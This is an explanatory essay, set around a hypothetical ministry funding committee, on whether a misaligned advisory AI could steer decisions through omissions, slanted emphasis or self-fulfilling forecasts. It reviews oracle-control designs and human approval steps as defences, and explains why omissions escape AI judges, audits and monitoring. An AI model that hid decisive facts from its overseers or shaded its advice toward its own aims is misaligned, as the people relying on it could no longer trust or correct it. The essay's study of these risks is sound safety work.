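# Whether a misaligned advisory AI could steer its overseers through selective or persuasive advice

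## What an advisory AI is and how advice could steer a decision

An advisory AI is a system whose only output is answers, analysis or recommendations, which people then act on or ignore. The older AI safety literature calls such a system an "oracle", and some writers proposed the design as a way to benefit from a very capable machine while people stay in control. How much control they would keep is disputed. If the system had aims of its own, it might still achieve them through what it recommends, stresses or leaves out, even though people make every decision. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a version of this risk, "decision sabotage within major governments", among eight risk pathways in a 2026 report on its own systems.

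### A funding committee and its advisor

Suppose a ministry has money for one large project and receives applications for a flood barrier, a rail link and a data centre. Each application runs to several hundred pages. An AI advisor reads all three and writes a briefing, which a committee reads and discusses before voting. By the ministry's own goals, the flood barrier is the best project and the data centre is the worst, mainly because the grid operator cannot connect the data centre until six years after its planned opening. This delay is disclosed in a letter in an annex to the application. Suppose also that the advisor has a goal the ministry does not share, which is to get the data centre approved.

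The most direct way for the advisor to sway the vote is to recommend the data centre. Committee members can see the recommendation and ask for reasons, and anyone who prefers the barrier knows what to argue against. The advisor could also make no recommendation but stress the data centre's merits, writing three paragraphs on jobs and tax revenue and opening the entry on the barrier with cost overruns at similar schemes abroad. Every sentence in that briefing might be true. Or it could write an even-handed briefing on all three projects but leave out the grid operator's letter. That omission then decides the vote, and no member has a reason to look for the missing information.

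In this case the AI is the advisor and the committee is the overseer. An overseer is the person or body that receives the advice, decides, and is responsible for checking the advisor. An advisor is misaligned if it has aims, or acts as if it had aims, that differ from those of the people it advises. The phrase "acts as if" leaves open whether a machine can want anything. Anthropic defines misalignment as a latent property of a specific computation that a model performs in a given context, a definition that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *Anthropic Risk Report*. On that definition, the same model could give the ministry sound advice about hospitals and misaligned advice about data centres.

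Steering means moving the overseer's decision toward the advisor's aim rather than the overseer's own. Selective advice is advice that steers by what it includes, stresses, orders or omits, even if every statement in it is true. The glowing write-up and the briefing without the letter are both examples. An advisor that misses the letter because it is on page 340 also harms the ministry, but this honest mistake is neither steering nor selective advice, because the advisor's next mistake is as likely to hurt the data centre as to help it.

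Public funders are already testing arrangements like this one. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's national research funder, wants to at least halve its grant processing times by 2031. One of the measures that UKRI (2026) announced in September is a retrospective trial that will compare what an AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on 2,267 British applications, using six fairly small models. The best model's ranking correlated only weakly with funding panel members' average scores (0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Individual panellists did not agree closely with one another either (0.38). This much disagreement makes steering harder to spot, because a slanted ranking will not stand out to a committee that expects honest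 advice to differ from its own view.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing a person's beliefs or choices by communication, honest or not. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use the word as an umbrella term for rational persuasion and manipulation. They distinguish persuasion from coercion, which works through threats and other irresistible incentives, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

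They define two kinds of persuasion, rational and manipulative. In both, a system produces output in a way likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Rational persuasion does this by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative persuasion exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of the person's decision-making. Deception, which instils false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. Accounts of manipulation between people usually mention intent, but neither of these definitions does, so a reader can apply them to a text without first determining what went on inside the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a later Google DeepMind team, adopts this framework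 for its experiments, though it describes manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing a person's capacity to reason.

Selective advice fits this scheme awkwardly. El-Sayed and colleagues list "cherry-picking", which means omitting relevant information or sharing it selectively, as a way of altering the environment in which people choose. They group it with anchoring, in which an opening figure or suggestion pulls later judgements towards it, and with framing outcomes as gains or losses. They rank this group as an intermediate risk, below outright deception, partly because nobody can avoid structuring information. Every briefing has an order and a length. They consider this structuring manipulative when, for instance, it exploits biases to hide or distract from the most relevant information. The missing letter probably meets that test. The three paragraphs on jobs are a harder case, and El-Sayed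 and colleagues concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", since a single conversation often mixes both kinds.

They also point out that rational persuasion can do harm. A person might be persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. Similarly, the members of the committee that never sees the grid letter may reason well from the facts they have and still choose the worst project.

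Manipulation therefore concerns how an advisor influences a decision, while steering concerns the outcome it pushes toward, and either can occur without the other. An advisor whose own goal is the data centre could steer with sound arguments alone, if enough of them exist. An advisor that fully shares the ministry's goals could manipulate the committee into funding the barrier by dwelling on pictures of drowned streets. A test that looks only for manipulative wording would flag the second advisor and miss the first.

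### Four links between an aim and an outcome

The advisor gets its data centre only if four things happen. In the table, a decision point is a step where a person must approve, reject or choose before the advice has any effect.

| Link | In the funding case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The advisor has an aim that differs from the ministry's, and pursues it in the briefing | Tests of what models do unprompted; inspection of their reasoning and internal workings |
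| Influence | The briefing changes how the committee votes | Experiments with advisors given a hidden objective; persuasion contests; field experiments |
| Survival | The decision gets through the remaining decision points: the minister, the treasury, the planning authority | Arguments about institutions; records of real decisions |
| Escape from scrutiny | Nobody finds the slant and reverses the decision while that is still possible | Experiments in which a judge assesses an advisor that knows more; real cases of reversal |

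Evidence about the aim is the hardest to get, because the text of an answer does not reveal it. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it when it does not. The model may produce the same sentence because it lacks the facts and generates something plausible, because it learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval, or because the false belief serves an objective, such as keeping the user engaged. To call the deception strategic, Shi and colleagues look for functional evidence that the system has an objective, represents internally that misleading the person would advance it, and selects the output on that basis. Researchers can look for this evidence by varying the incentives and watching whether the answers change, reading the model's written reasoning,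 comparing stated intentions with later actions, or probing the model's internal representations.

Experiments on influence usually avoid this difficulty by instructing a model to favour one option. Researchers hide the instruction from participants and measure whether their choices change. Such experiments can show that slanted advice works on people in that setting, but not that a model would slant its advice without the instruction. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative cues separately from how much people change their minds, and they found that the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict the amount of change.

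At the survival link, a system's capability (what it can do when asked) may differ most from its power to change the world around it. A planning authority, for example, is likely to ask about the grid connection regardless of what the committee read. But the number of decision points depends on how an institution uses its advisor, and some institutions remove them. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that in September 2026 CRANE, a UKRI-funded network, used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person had read them. For those proposals, the tool made the decision instead of advising on it. For the people judging the rest, the effect resembled a large-scale omission, because they could not choose proposals they never saw.

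In a larger American case, people were involved at every step but did little checking. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, used ChatGPT to identify National Endowment for the Humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. One of them testified to entering the prompts without defining that term or knowing how ChatGPT understood it, according to the Miami Herald's *DOGE slammed by judge for AI use in cutting $100 million*. The endowment cancelled more than 1,400 grants. Judge Colleen McMahon found "not a scintilla of evidence" that the staff had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's rationales. She also wrote that the process did not "even resemble" the endowment's ordinary grant review, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026).

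Neither case involved a misaligned AI, as far as anyone has shown. In the American one, the slant came from the question that officials put to the system. Both cases are still relevant to survival and scrutiny, because people objected and the decisions were reopened or overturned, though at very different speeds. CRANE agreed to reassess every application within ten days of the first news report, according to *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The endowment announced the humanities grant cancellations in April 2025, and the judge temporarily blocked them that year, but her permanent ruling came only in May 2026, according to *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (Collins, 2026). Whether thirteen months counts as "in time" depends on the decision, since a court can restore a grant, but a half-built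 data centre is harder to undo. The losing applicants in both cases also learned that an AI had been involved, whereas the engineers behind the flood barrier would receive an ordinary refusal letter from a committee of people.

Because all four links must hold, the chance of a steered outcome is a product:

P(steered outcome) = P(aim) × P(influence, given the aim) × P(survival, given both) × P(escape from scrutiny, given all three)

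If each factor were one half, the result would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who finds each step plausible may still think the whole unlikely. The risk could be higher for two reasons. The factors may not be independent, since an advisor that can predict what the treasury will ask can choose a slant that those questions won't expose. The aim, if present, may also persist from one decision to the next. With the same invented figures, an advisor that has the aim succeeds in 1 decision out of 8, so its chance of succeeding at least once in 20 separate decisions is 1 − (7/8)^20, or about 93%. Allowing for the even chance that it has no such aim, the overall chance is about 47%. That estimate is too high if the ministry drops the advisor the first time someone catches it slanting its advice.

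### Why a slanted answer is harder to see than a false one

Much therefore depends on how easily a checker can detect the slant, and omissions are harder to detect than false statements. If the briefing put the grid connection in the wrong year, anyone could compare that sentence with the operator's letter. But if the briefing does not mention the grid, the checker must already know, or work out, what a complete briefing would have contained.

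Shi and colleagues separate three ways of misleading: fabrication, omission, and pragmatic distortion, in which technically true statements mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. They suggest that a strategically deceptive system might prefer true but misleading statements because these get past simple fact-checking. Of the 50 benchmarks (standard tests for models) they surveyed, all cover fabrication, nine cover omission, and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news article previews, likewise describes factually correct content that misleads through critical omissions as an underexplored form of deception.

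One remedy is to have a second AI check the first. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using medical notes that an AI drafts from a recorded consultation. They gave AI judges the transcript and pairs of notes that differed by one planted flaw, and asked them to score both notes. When the flaw was an added or altered statement, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the design of the judge. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions did not help much. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still found only 37% of the notes with omissions.

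These judges were machines, and the result may not carry over to people. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as plain errors. But physicians know what a complete note should contain. A committee judging a data centre application may have no such template, and to list the facts in several hundred pages, it would have to do the reading it had given to the advisor.

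## Arguments that answers alone can steer events

The main argument against relying on oracles for safety predates today's chatbots. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways to control an oracle and concluded that one might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gave the argument its best-known form. He was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, and parts of the argument depend on that assumption, while others apply to much weaker systems.

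Bostrom starts with a machine in a sealed box, with no robotic arms or internet connection. Somebody still reads what it writes, and that person can act in the physical world and online. Bostrom calls such people gatekeepers and warns that they "are not secure systems". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk, reportedly persuaded some volunteer gatekeepers to "release" him when he played the AI in text-only role-plays, but this evidence is anecdotal because the transcripts are unpublished. Bostrom also describes an oracle that steers events without leaving its box, by shading its answers so that people promote its hidden agenda.

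### The argument and its premises

The argument rests on four premises:

1. People act on the advisor's answers, so different answers lead to different events.
2. The process that selects the answers favours some of those events over others.
3. That process links answers to events well enough to find an answer that brings about a favoured event.
4. The people who receive such an answer cannot reliably recognise it and set it aside.

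If all four are true, the advisor steers events without acting on anything directly.

It is hard to deny that people act on answers, since nobody would pay for an advisor whose answers changed nothing. Bostrom considers a completely isolated system safe only in the sense that it is useless. He also argues that an oracle could enable as much as a machine that carries out commands, because its users could ask for step-by-step instructions, or even for the source code of such a machine. This is the most an oracle could bring about if people did everything it recommended. A ministry that follows one recommendation in five gives its advisor far less influence, and how much institutions dilute advice is a separate dispute.

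There is more disagreement about whether the selection of answers favours particular events. Bostrom describes an oracle with the apparently harmless goal of answering every question as accurately as possible. It would score better on easier questions, so it would have a reason to use its answers to get people to ask them. Bostrom's remedy is to give the oracle a single question, end the program as soon as it answers, and reset the machine before asking another, so that no version of it gains from influencing later questions.

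Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* argues more generally that a question-answering machine must have goals, because it needs powerful optimisation to choose efficient problem-solving strategies and acquire the information for good answers. This argument shows that a capable oracle must search well for answers, but not that the search takes into account what happens after somebody reads them. A chess program, for example, searches hard for good moves without taking into account how they affect its opponent's life outside the game.

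Bostrom relies most on superintelligence in his premise about skill. He suggests that a machine with superhuman social skills might need very little communication to get people to do what it wants. This was conjecture in 2014, though experimenters have since measured what happens when they cap the length of an AI's messages. A weaker system may not need to foresee how its answers will affect people, because training can partly substitute for that foresight. If developers reward the answers after which customers renew a subscription, training will make such answers more likely even if nothing inside the system predicts a renewal. This requires many similar cases with quick feedback. A ministry that chooses one large project every few years provides neither, so an advisor steering that choice would have to rely on general knowledge of how committees behave.

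Bostrom himself raises several objections to the claim that people cannot recognise a slanted answer. Some answers, such as mathematical proofs, are hard to find but easy to check. Where checking takes a lot of work, operators can check a random sample. If an oracle gave wrong answers at random 10% of the time, a sample of 30 would have only about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of containing no errors, so an error-free sample would be good evidence of reliability. But Bostrom acknowledges that a deceptive oracle might lie only where it expects nobody to be able to check. Even a large sample would then contain no detectable errors. An advisor to the funding committee, for example, could get every date and cost right and still slant its judgement of which project best fits the national strategy.

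Another of Bostrom's checks uses several oracles with slightly different code and information. If they cannot communicate, and a simple program passes on only the answers they all agree on, their agreement is some evidence of truth. There are many ways to deviate from the truth, and separate oracles might not settle on the same one. The evidence is weaker if shared training data biases them all in the same direction. An overseer who suspects a bias can also discount the advice, as rational listeners do in economists' models, but needs some idea of the bias's direction.

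These checks explain why Bostrom does not dismiss oracles. He thinks an oracle would be easier to confine than other kinds of superintelligence, and sees this as a reason to build one first. One of his reservations is that even an obedient oracle would give great power to whoever asks the questions.

### The dispute over tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the most direct challenge to the second premise in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, part of which *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces. He argued that the institute's researchers had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no overall quantity to maximise,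 so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate from existing data which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely effects and other actions that scored well. Neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a deceptive display. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but that would be an error rather than deception. If the tool needed more data, it could display a proposal for collecting the data and leave the decision to people.

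Karnofsky considered a tool different from the oracles the institute had discussed, which were either hostile agents confined to a box or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool would have no wishes. He thought it should be the default picture of advanced AI, since nearly all existing software could run as a tool.

Yudkowsky replied the same year. He did not reject planning tools outright, but he thought displaying a plan was much harder than the word "display" implied. A driver can understand a route shown on a map, but the full explanation for a chess computer's recommended pawn move is a tree of billions of positions, which no person can read. The program must choose a short explanation from a vast number of possible ones, and its designers must give it some criterion for choosing.

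Yudkowsky argued that the two obvious criteria for selecting which explanation to show the user are both dangerous. The program could select the explanation that gives the user the most accurate beliefs about what will happen. In an example he adapted from a reader, a patient asks such a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the disease will soon be fatal, the patient gives up, and the forecast comes true at no cost. If the program instead selects the explanation that leads to the best result by its own measure, it will show a falsehood whenever doing so leads the user to a higher-scoring result.

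Karnofsky was right that calculating and ranking options gives a program no reason to mislead anyone, and that programmers who write the display step by hand can keep it that way. His case is strongest where the options are few and people can inspect them. But Yudkowsky was right that summarizing something complicated means choosing what to include, and that choice can go wrong even if the ranking behind it is sound. The funding committee could easily read a ranking of three projects. The danger is that a briefing condensed from several hundred pages could leave out the grid operator's letter.

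Much therefore depends on how developers build the display step. Developers of current chat models produce this step through training rather than writing it by hand. Part of that training uses ratings of whole answers, which selects text for its effect on the raters. Google Maps was reassuring because nothing adjusted its display to influence the driver. Training on ratings removes that reassurance, although it does not give a model a plan for the world.

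Bostrom, writing two years after the exchange, agreed that ordinary software is safe partly because it lacks ambition, but he worried about what a powerful search might find. He describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor engineers would normally use. The winning circuit used its own board as a radio receiver and amplified signals from nearby computers, which met the formal criterion in a way nobody had intended. A search for the most convincing briefing, or for the plan with the highest predicted score, could likewise find something that its users would reject if they understood it. If they followed the plan anyway, the result would be the same as if the machine had carried it out.

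Asking the system to describe the consequences first may not solve this. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, points out that any preview must leave out almost everything about the future. The system has to draw attention to the features people would object to. A system that misunderstands their values will fail to identify those features, and can omit the decisive one without intending to deceive.

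The two also disagreed about whether tools would remain tools. Yudkowsky noted that much software already acts without user confirmation, including programs that reallocate a computer's memory and trading systems that place orders faster than anyone could approve them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* extends this point, arguing that agents will tend to displace tools because they are more useful. This forecast about what people will build gives no reason to think that a system that remains a tool will deceive its users.

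Karnofsky later became much more concerned about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he recalled having assumed that experts had good reasons to be unconcerned, and that the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for one of them. He came to believe that no established field had the relevant expertise. He therefore stopped assuming that experts had already dealt with the problem, but this does not answer the argument about Google Maps.

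### Predictions that make themselves true

An advisor scored only on accuracy can also steer events without any hidden agenda when its forecasts affect the events they describe. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts share prices. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the oracle should give.

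Suppose an oracle publishes the probability that a bank will fail this year. If the published figure is above one half, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 98%. Otherwise it fails with probability 5%. Only two forecasts, 98% and 5%, are self-consistent, meaning that the forecast equals the probability that results from publishing it.

A common way to score forecasts is by squared error. If the forecast is p, the error is (1 − p)² when the bank fails and p² when it survives, and lower is better. The expected errors are:

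| Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98² = 0.0196 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475 |

The forecast of collapse has the better expected score, by 0.028, so an oracle that maximises accuracy will publish it and raise the bank's chance of failure from 5% to 98%. The expected error of a self-consistent forecast is p(1 − p), which is smallest when p is close to 0 or 1, so the oracle scores best with the more predictable outcome, whether that is failure or survival. If the calm forecast had led to a 1% chance of failure, its expected error would have been 0.0099 and the oracle would have chosen it.

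This kind of steering is hard to detect from a track record. If the same situation arose at 1,000 banks, the oracle would forecast 98% each time and about 980 banks would fail. An auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would find the forecasts almost perfectly calibrated. Comparing several oracles, as Bostrom suggests, would not help either, because every oracle with the same scoring rule would independently arrive at 98%.

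The effect can occur with a small audience if the readers control the outcome. Suppose the funding committee asks its advisor how likely the rail link is to open by 2035. A forecast of 1% would lead the committee not to fund the link, which would then have a 1% chance of opening, perhaps through a private investor. A forecast of 70% would lead the committee to fund it, and it would then have a 70% chance. The expected squared errors are 0.0099 and 0.21, so an advisor that maximises accuracy would talk the committee out of funding the rail link and any other project with an uncertain future.

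Whether a real system would behave like this depends on how it learned to forecast. Historical records contain no cases in which the new system's own forecasts affected the outcome. Rubi and Johannes point out that a system trained on such records could learn to predict either what will happen once people hear its forecast or what would happen if they never heard it. Both rules fit the records equally well, and they give different forecasts only when people start using the system. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle that ignores the effects of its own predictions "consequence-blind". They consider this the ideal for safety, but they think it is unlikely to arise by default and do not know how to train for it.

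Training on live forecasts can make the problem worse. Reinforcement learning tries different answers and strengthens those that score well, so over many similar banks it would tend to arrive at the 98% forecast. Ordinary supervised training instead moves each forecast towards the recorded outcome, as if the forecast had not affected it. If forecasts began around 60%, almost every bank would fail and training would raise them to 98%, whereas forecasts that began around 30% would fall to 5% because few banks would fail. Supervised training can therefore settle on the harmful result by accident, even though it does not select for the more predictable one.

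Rubi and Johannes argue that, because life is chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which people are dead or under the control of a hostile machine. This much more extreme danger requires an oracle that has enormous influence and deliberately searches for predictable futures, whereas the bank and rail link examples require only that people believe the forecast and act on it.

### Counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles

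In 2017 Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke designed two oracles that would give useful answers without an incentive to manipulate anyone, even if the oracles were indifferent to human welfare. Both designs treat each question as a separate episode and make the oracle's reward depend only on that episode, much as in Bostrom's proposal to reset the machine after every answer.

Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. It works as follows:

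1. The operators ask a question, and the oracle writes its answer to a sealed file.
2. A random device that the oracle cannot influence decides whether to erase the answer, say in one case out of a hundred.
3. If the device erases the answer, nobody reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the real outcome and gives the oracle a reward for accuracy.
4. If the device does not erase the answer, people read it and use it. The oracle's reward is then zero, whatever happens.

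The reward can be written as

R = I(E) × S(a, y)

Here E is the event that the device erases the answer, and I(E) is 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not. S(a, y) is the accuracy score for answer a when the outcome is y. The expected reward is therefore

expected R = P(E) × (expected S(a, y), given E)

The oracle cannot change P(E), so it does best by maximising its expected score in the cases where the device erases the answer. Nobody reads the answer in those cases, so it cannot affect the outcome. Manipulative wording would not increase the reward, because the reward is fixed at zero whenever somebody reads the answer.

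In the bank example, if the oracle's answer is erased, depositors see no forecast and stay calm, and the bank fails with probability 5%. The oracle therefore answers 5%. The probability stays at 5% when the operators publish that figure, so the counterfactual design has removed the incentive to forecast a collapse.

The design can also help when a warning prevents the event it describes. Suppose another bank will fail with probability 60% unless the published forecast is above 50%, in which case the regulator steps in and the probability drops to 5%. No published forecast can match the probability that results from publishing it. An oracle that minimises squared error after publication does best by answering exactly 50%, which guarantees an error of 0.25, because every other forecast has a higher expected error. But 50% is not high enough to make the regulator act. A counterfactual oracle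 answers 60%, so the regulator steps in and the bank probably survives.

In that example, the counterfactual oracle's 60% describes a world without the warning, so the regulator cannot use it to learn how safe the bank is once the warning is out. A ministry also cannot ask what will happen if it follows the oracle's own plan, because the oracle only predicts what happens when nobody reads its answer. The method also needs a measurable outcome, which a question like "Which project best serves the ministry's goals?" lacks unless people first agree on how to score it. Finally, the operators must sometimes go without an answer, possibly when they need one most.

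Rubi and Johannes identify a more practical weakness. Operators who lose an answer will want to ask again, perhaps reworded. If they read the second answer, it can influence the outcome that the automatic system uses to score the first. Information can also leak through other oracles. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if people will read the other's forecast but not its own. The forecasts then adjust to each other until the pair is self-consistent, which restores the original problem. Rubi and Johannes conclude that avoiding this would require an oracle that predicts a world where no oracles can exist, and they do not know how to train one. Its forecasts would also be less useful, because they would describe a world different from ours.

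Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle has readers but a very small vocabulary. The operators write a short list of permissible answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the numbers from 1 to 400, and the oracle picks one. Its reward is

R = S(a, y), where a must be one of a₁, a₂, …, aₙ

The oracle chooses its answer from a list. A choice from n answers conveys at most log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit and a whole number up to 400 conveys less than nine. The oracle cannot write a speech that persuades a reader to release it or increase its reward, because the list contains no such speech. The operators also check the answer and settle the reward before the episode ends, so the oracle gains no reward from effects that appear later.

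This protects against manipulation through wording, but a decision can take very few bits to convey. Choosing among the flood barrier, the rail link and the data centre takes only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the committee asks which project to fund and always accepts the answer, an AI that can only pick from those three options still controls the decision. The bank example also still applies, since either "likely to fail" or "unlikely to fail" could be self-fulfilling. The low-bandwidth design removes the incentive to manipulate only when the reward comes from a check that the answer cannot influence.

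A low-bandwidth oracle is therefore best suited to questions that people can divide into small parts and verify one at a time. A good example is "On which page does the grid operator give a connection date?", because the answer is a single number and a committee member can check that page. The oracle cannot write a briefing, explain its reasons or propose a fourth project that nobody listed. It is also unsuited to judgements that the committee cannot check independently.

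A long series of questions also needs care. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different sequences (2^20), so an oracle that gained from the series as a whole could use it to send a message. Treating each answer as a separate episode, and verifying it before asking the next question, is meant to prevent this. Several oracles used side by side could also each supply part of a dangerous message, so Armstrong and O'Rorke require special precautions for them. Questions that are both safe and worth asking are not easy to find. Armstrong later ran a contest, listed on LessWrong's *Oracle AI* page, that offered $1,000 for good ones.

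### Scientist AI and conditional questions

In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and colleagues revived the idea of a powerful system without aims of its own under the name "Scientist AI". Their proposed system would explain the world from observations, without acting in it or learning to imitate or please people. A world model would generate theories to account for the data, and a second component would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly to avoid overconfidence, so when several theories fit the evidence, the answer would reflect all of them. Bengio and colleagues wanted the system to assist human researchers and to act as a guardrail that assesses the actions of other AI systems.

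The proposal resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, but it addresses a problem that doesn't arise for Google Maps. Programmers can write route-planning software by hand, whereas a general advisor has to be trained, and training can introduce aims that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues therefore change what the training rewards. Training a system to estimate how probable a statement is, given the evidence, gives it less incentive to choose words for their effect than training it on readers' approval. Researchers still have to show that developers can build such a system at a useful scale and that training it does not introduce unintended aims.

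In the bank example, good estimates alone do not determine the answer, because "Will the bank fail?" has two correct answers if depositors are going to read the reply. A user could instead ask how likely the bank is to fail if a 98% forecast is published, and how likely if a 5% forecast is published. The answers, 98% and 5%, show that publishing the higher forecast would cause the collapse. The people responsible can then decide what to publish, instead of the system choosing between the two outcomes for them.

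This approach works only if the user knows which conditions to include. A user who does not realise that depositors will react has no reason to ask the second question, just as the funding committee had no reason to look for the grid operator's letter. An advisor that volunteered the missing condition would be more useful, but it would again be deciding what its readers need to know.

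## Arguments that human decision points limit an advisor

An advisor that chooses what its readers learn still needs them to act. In the funding case, a successful briefing wins one committee vote, and then the minister, the treasury and the planning authority can each refuse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor based a general case for optimism on such obstacles in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and accept that its capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they deny that people must lose control as a result.

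### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think the word "superintelligence" conflates power with capability. They split the feared loss of control into two steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, and that power then puts them beyond control. They would rather prevent the first step, whereas people who worry about superintelligence tend to regard it as unstoppable and so try to give powerful systems the right goals. A system can become superb at analysing grid connections without gaining the authority to connect anything, because institutions grant that authority and can withhold it. Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in a September 2025 guide for readers of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, writing that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving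 its own design.

The argument applies well to an advisory AI, since all of an advisor's power comes from people following its advice. But this also means that its power grows when people follow its advice more often, even if its capability stays the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that requiring a person to approve everything gives up much of the benefit of automation, so the person either becomes "a rubber stamp" or loses out to a competitor with a less safe system. They do not rely on this arrangement, but it is how an advisory AI works, since nothing happens until a person approves it. The staff who cancelled the humanities grants with ChatGPT's help were formally in charge of every cancellation.

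The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends controls that need less constant attention. Auditing tests a system before use and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring alerts people when the system behaves unexpectedly. Under the rule of "least privilege", borrowed from computer security, a system gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that mistakes do less harm.

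These controls would help the ministry to different degrees. Least privilege could keep the advisor away from committee members' emails and voting records, which would make it harder to tailor a briefing to them. But the advisor would still have access to the applications, which is all it needs to leave out the grid operator's letter. Monitoring catches little when a briefing looks like every other briefing. Auditing could work if the ministry makes many similar decisions. Suppose auditors reread old briefings and find ten serious omissions, nine of which favoured data centres. If honest mistakes were equally likely to fall either way, a tilt at least that strong towards data centres would occur only about 1% of the time (11/1,024). But the auditors would have to repeat the reading and know which tilt to look for. Reversibility requires the least from the overseer. If the ministry pays in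 stages and releases the second payment only once the grid operator has confirmed a date, it is protected even if nobody ever suspects the briefing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with consequential ones. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail the minor tasks and never be given the consequential ones. This filter is weaker against an advisor whose aims diverge from its overseers' only on some subjects. An advisor with divergent aims only on data centres, for example, would give sound advice on hospitals and then be trusted to advise on data centres. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well during testing and badly later, but they call deception an engineering problem, because developers can inspect the system from the inside and better AI also improves the detection of deception.

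Finally, they expect market forces to punish poorly controlled AI, since errors are bad for business. Their own examples suggest that this would fail where harm is hard to trace. Unsafe self-driving cars hurt the companies that made them, because a crash is easy to trace to the car. Social media companies faced much less pressure, because it is very hard to prove which harms their recommendation algorithms caused. Bad advice looks more like the social media case. If the data centre stands idle for six years, the ministry may blame the grid operator, the builder or its own committee long before it considers the briefing.

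### What several approvals can and cannot stop

Decision points reduce a steered project's chances by multiplication. Suppose the data centre needs five approvals, and the advisor's slant gives it a 70% chance at each. If the approvers judge independently, the chance of getting all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168, or about 17%.

Even if the advisor usually wins the argument at each of the five stages, the data centre will still usually be rejected at one of them. Even so, slanted advice can greatly improve its chances. If honest advice would have given the data centre a 40% chance at each stage, it would have passed all five only 1% of the time, so the slanted advice has made approval about 16 times as likely.

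Independence does most of the work in this calculation. Suppose the treasury official, the minister's aide and the planning officer all put their questions to the same advisor, or to copies of the same model. They may then be persuaded together or not at all. Let c be the probability that all five approvers go by the same advice, in which case they all approve 70% of the time and all refuse otherwise. With probability 1 − c they judge independently. Then

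P(all five approve) = 0.7c + 0.168(1 − c)

| Chance that all five follow the same advice (c) | Chance of five approvals |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 57% |
| 1 | 70% |

In every row, each of the five approvers refuses the data centre 30% of the time. Studying them one at a time therefore would not show whether the ministry had five safeguards or one.

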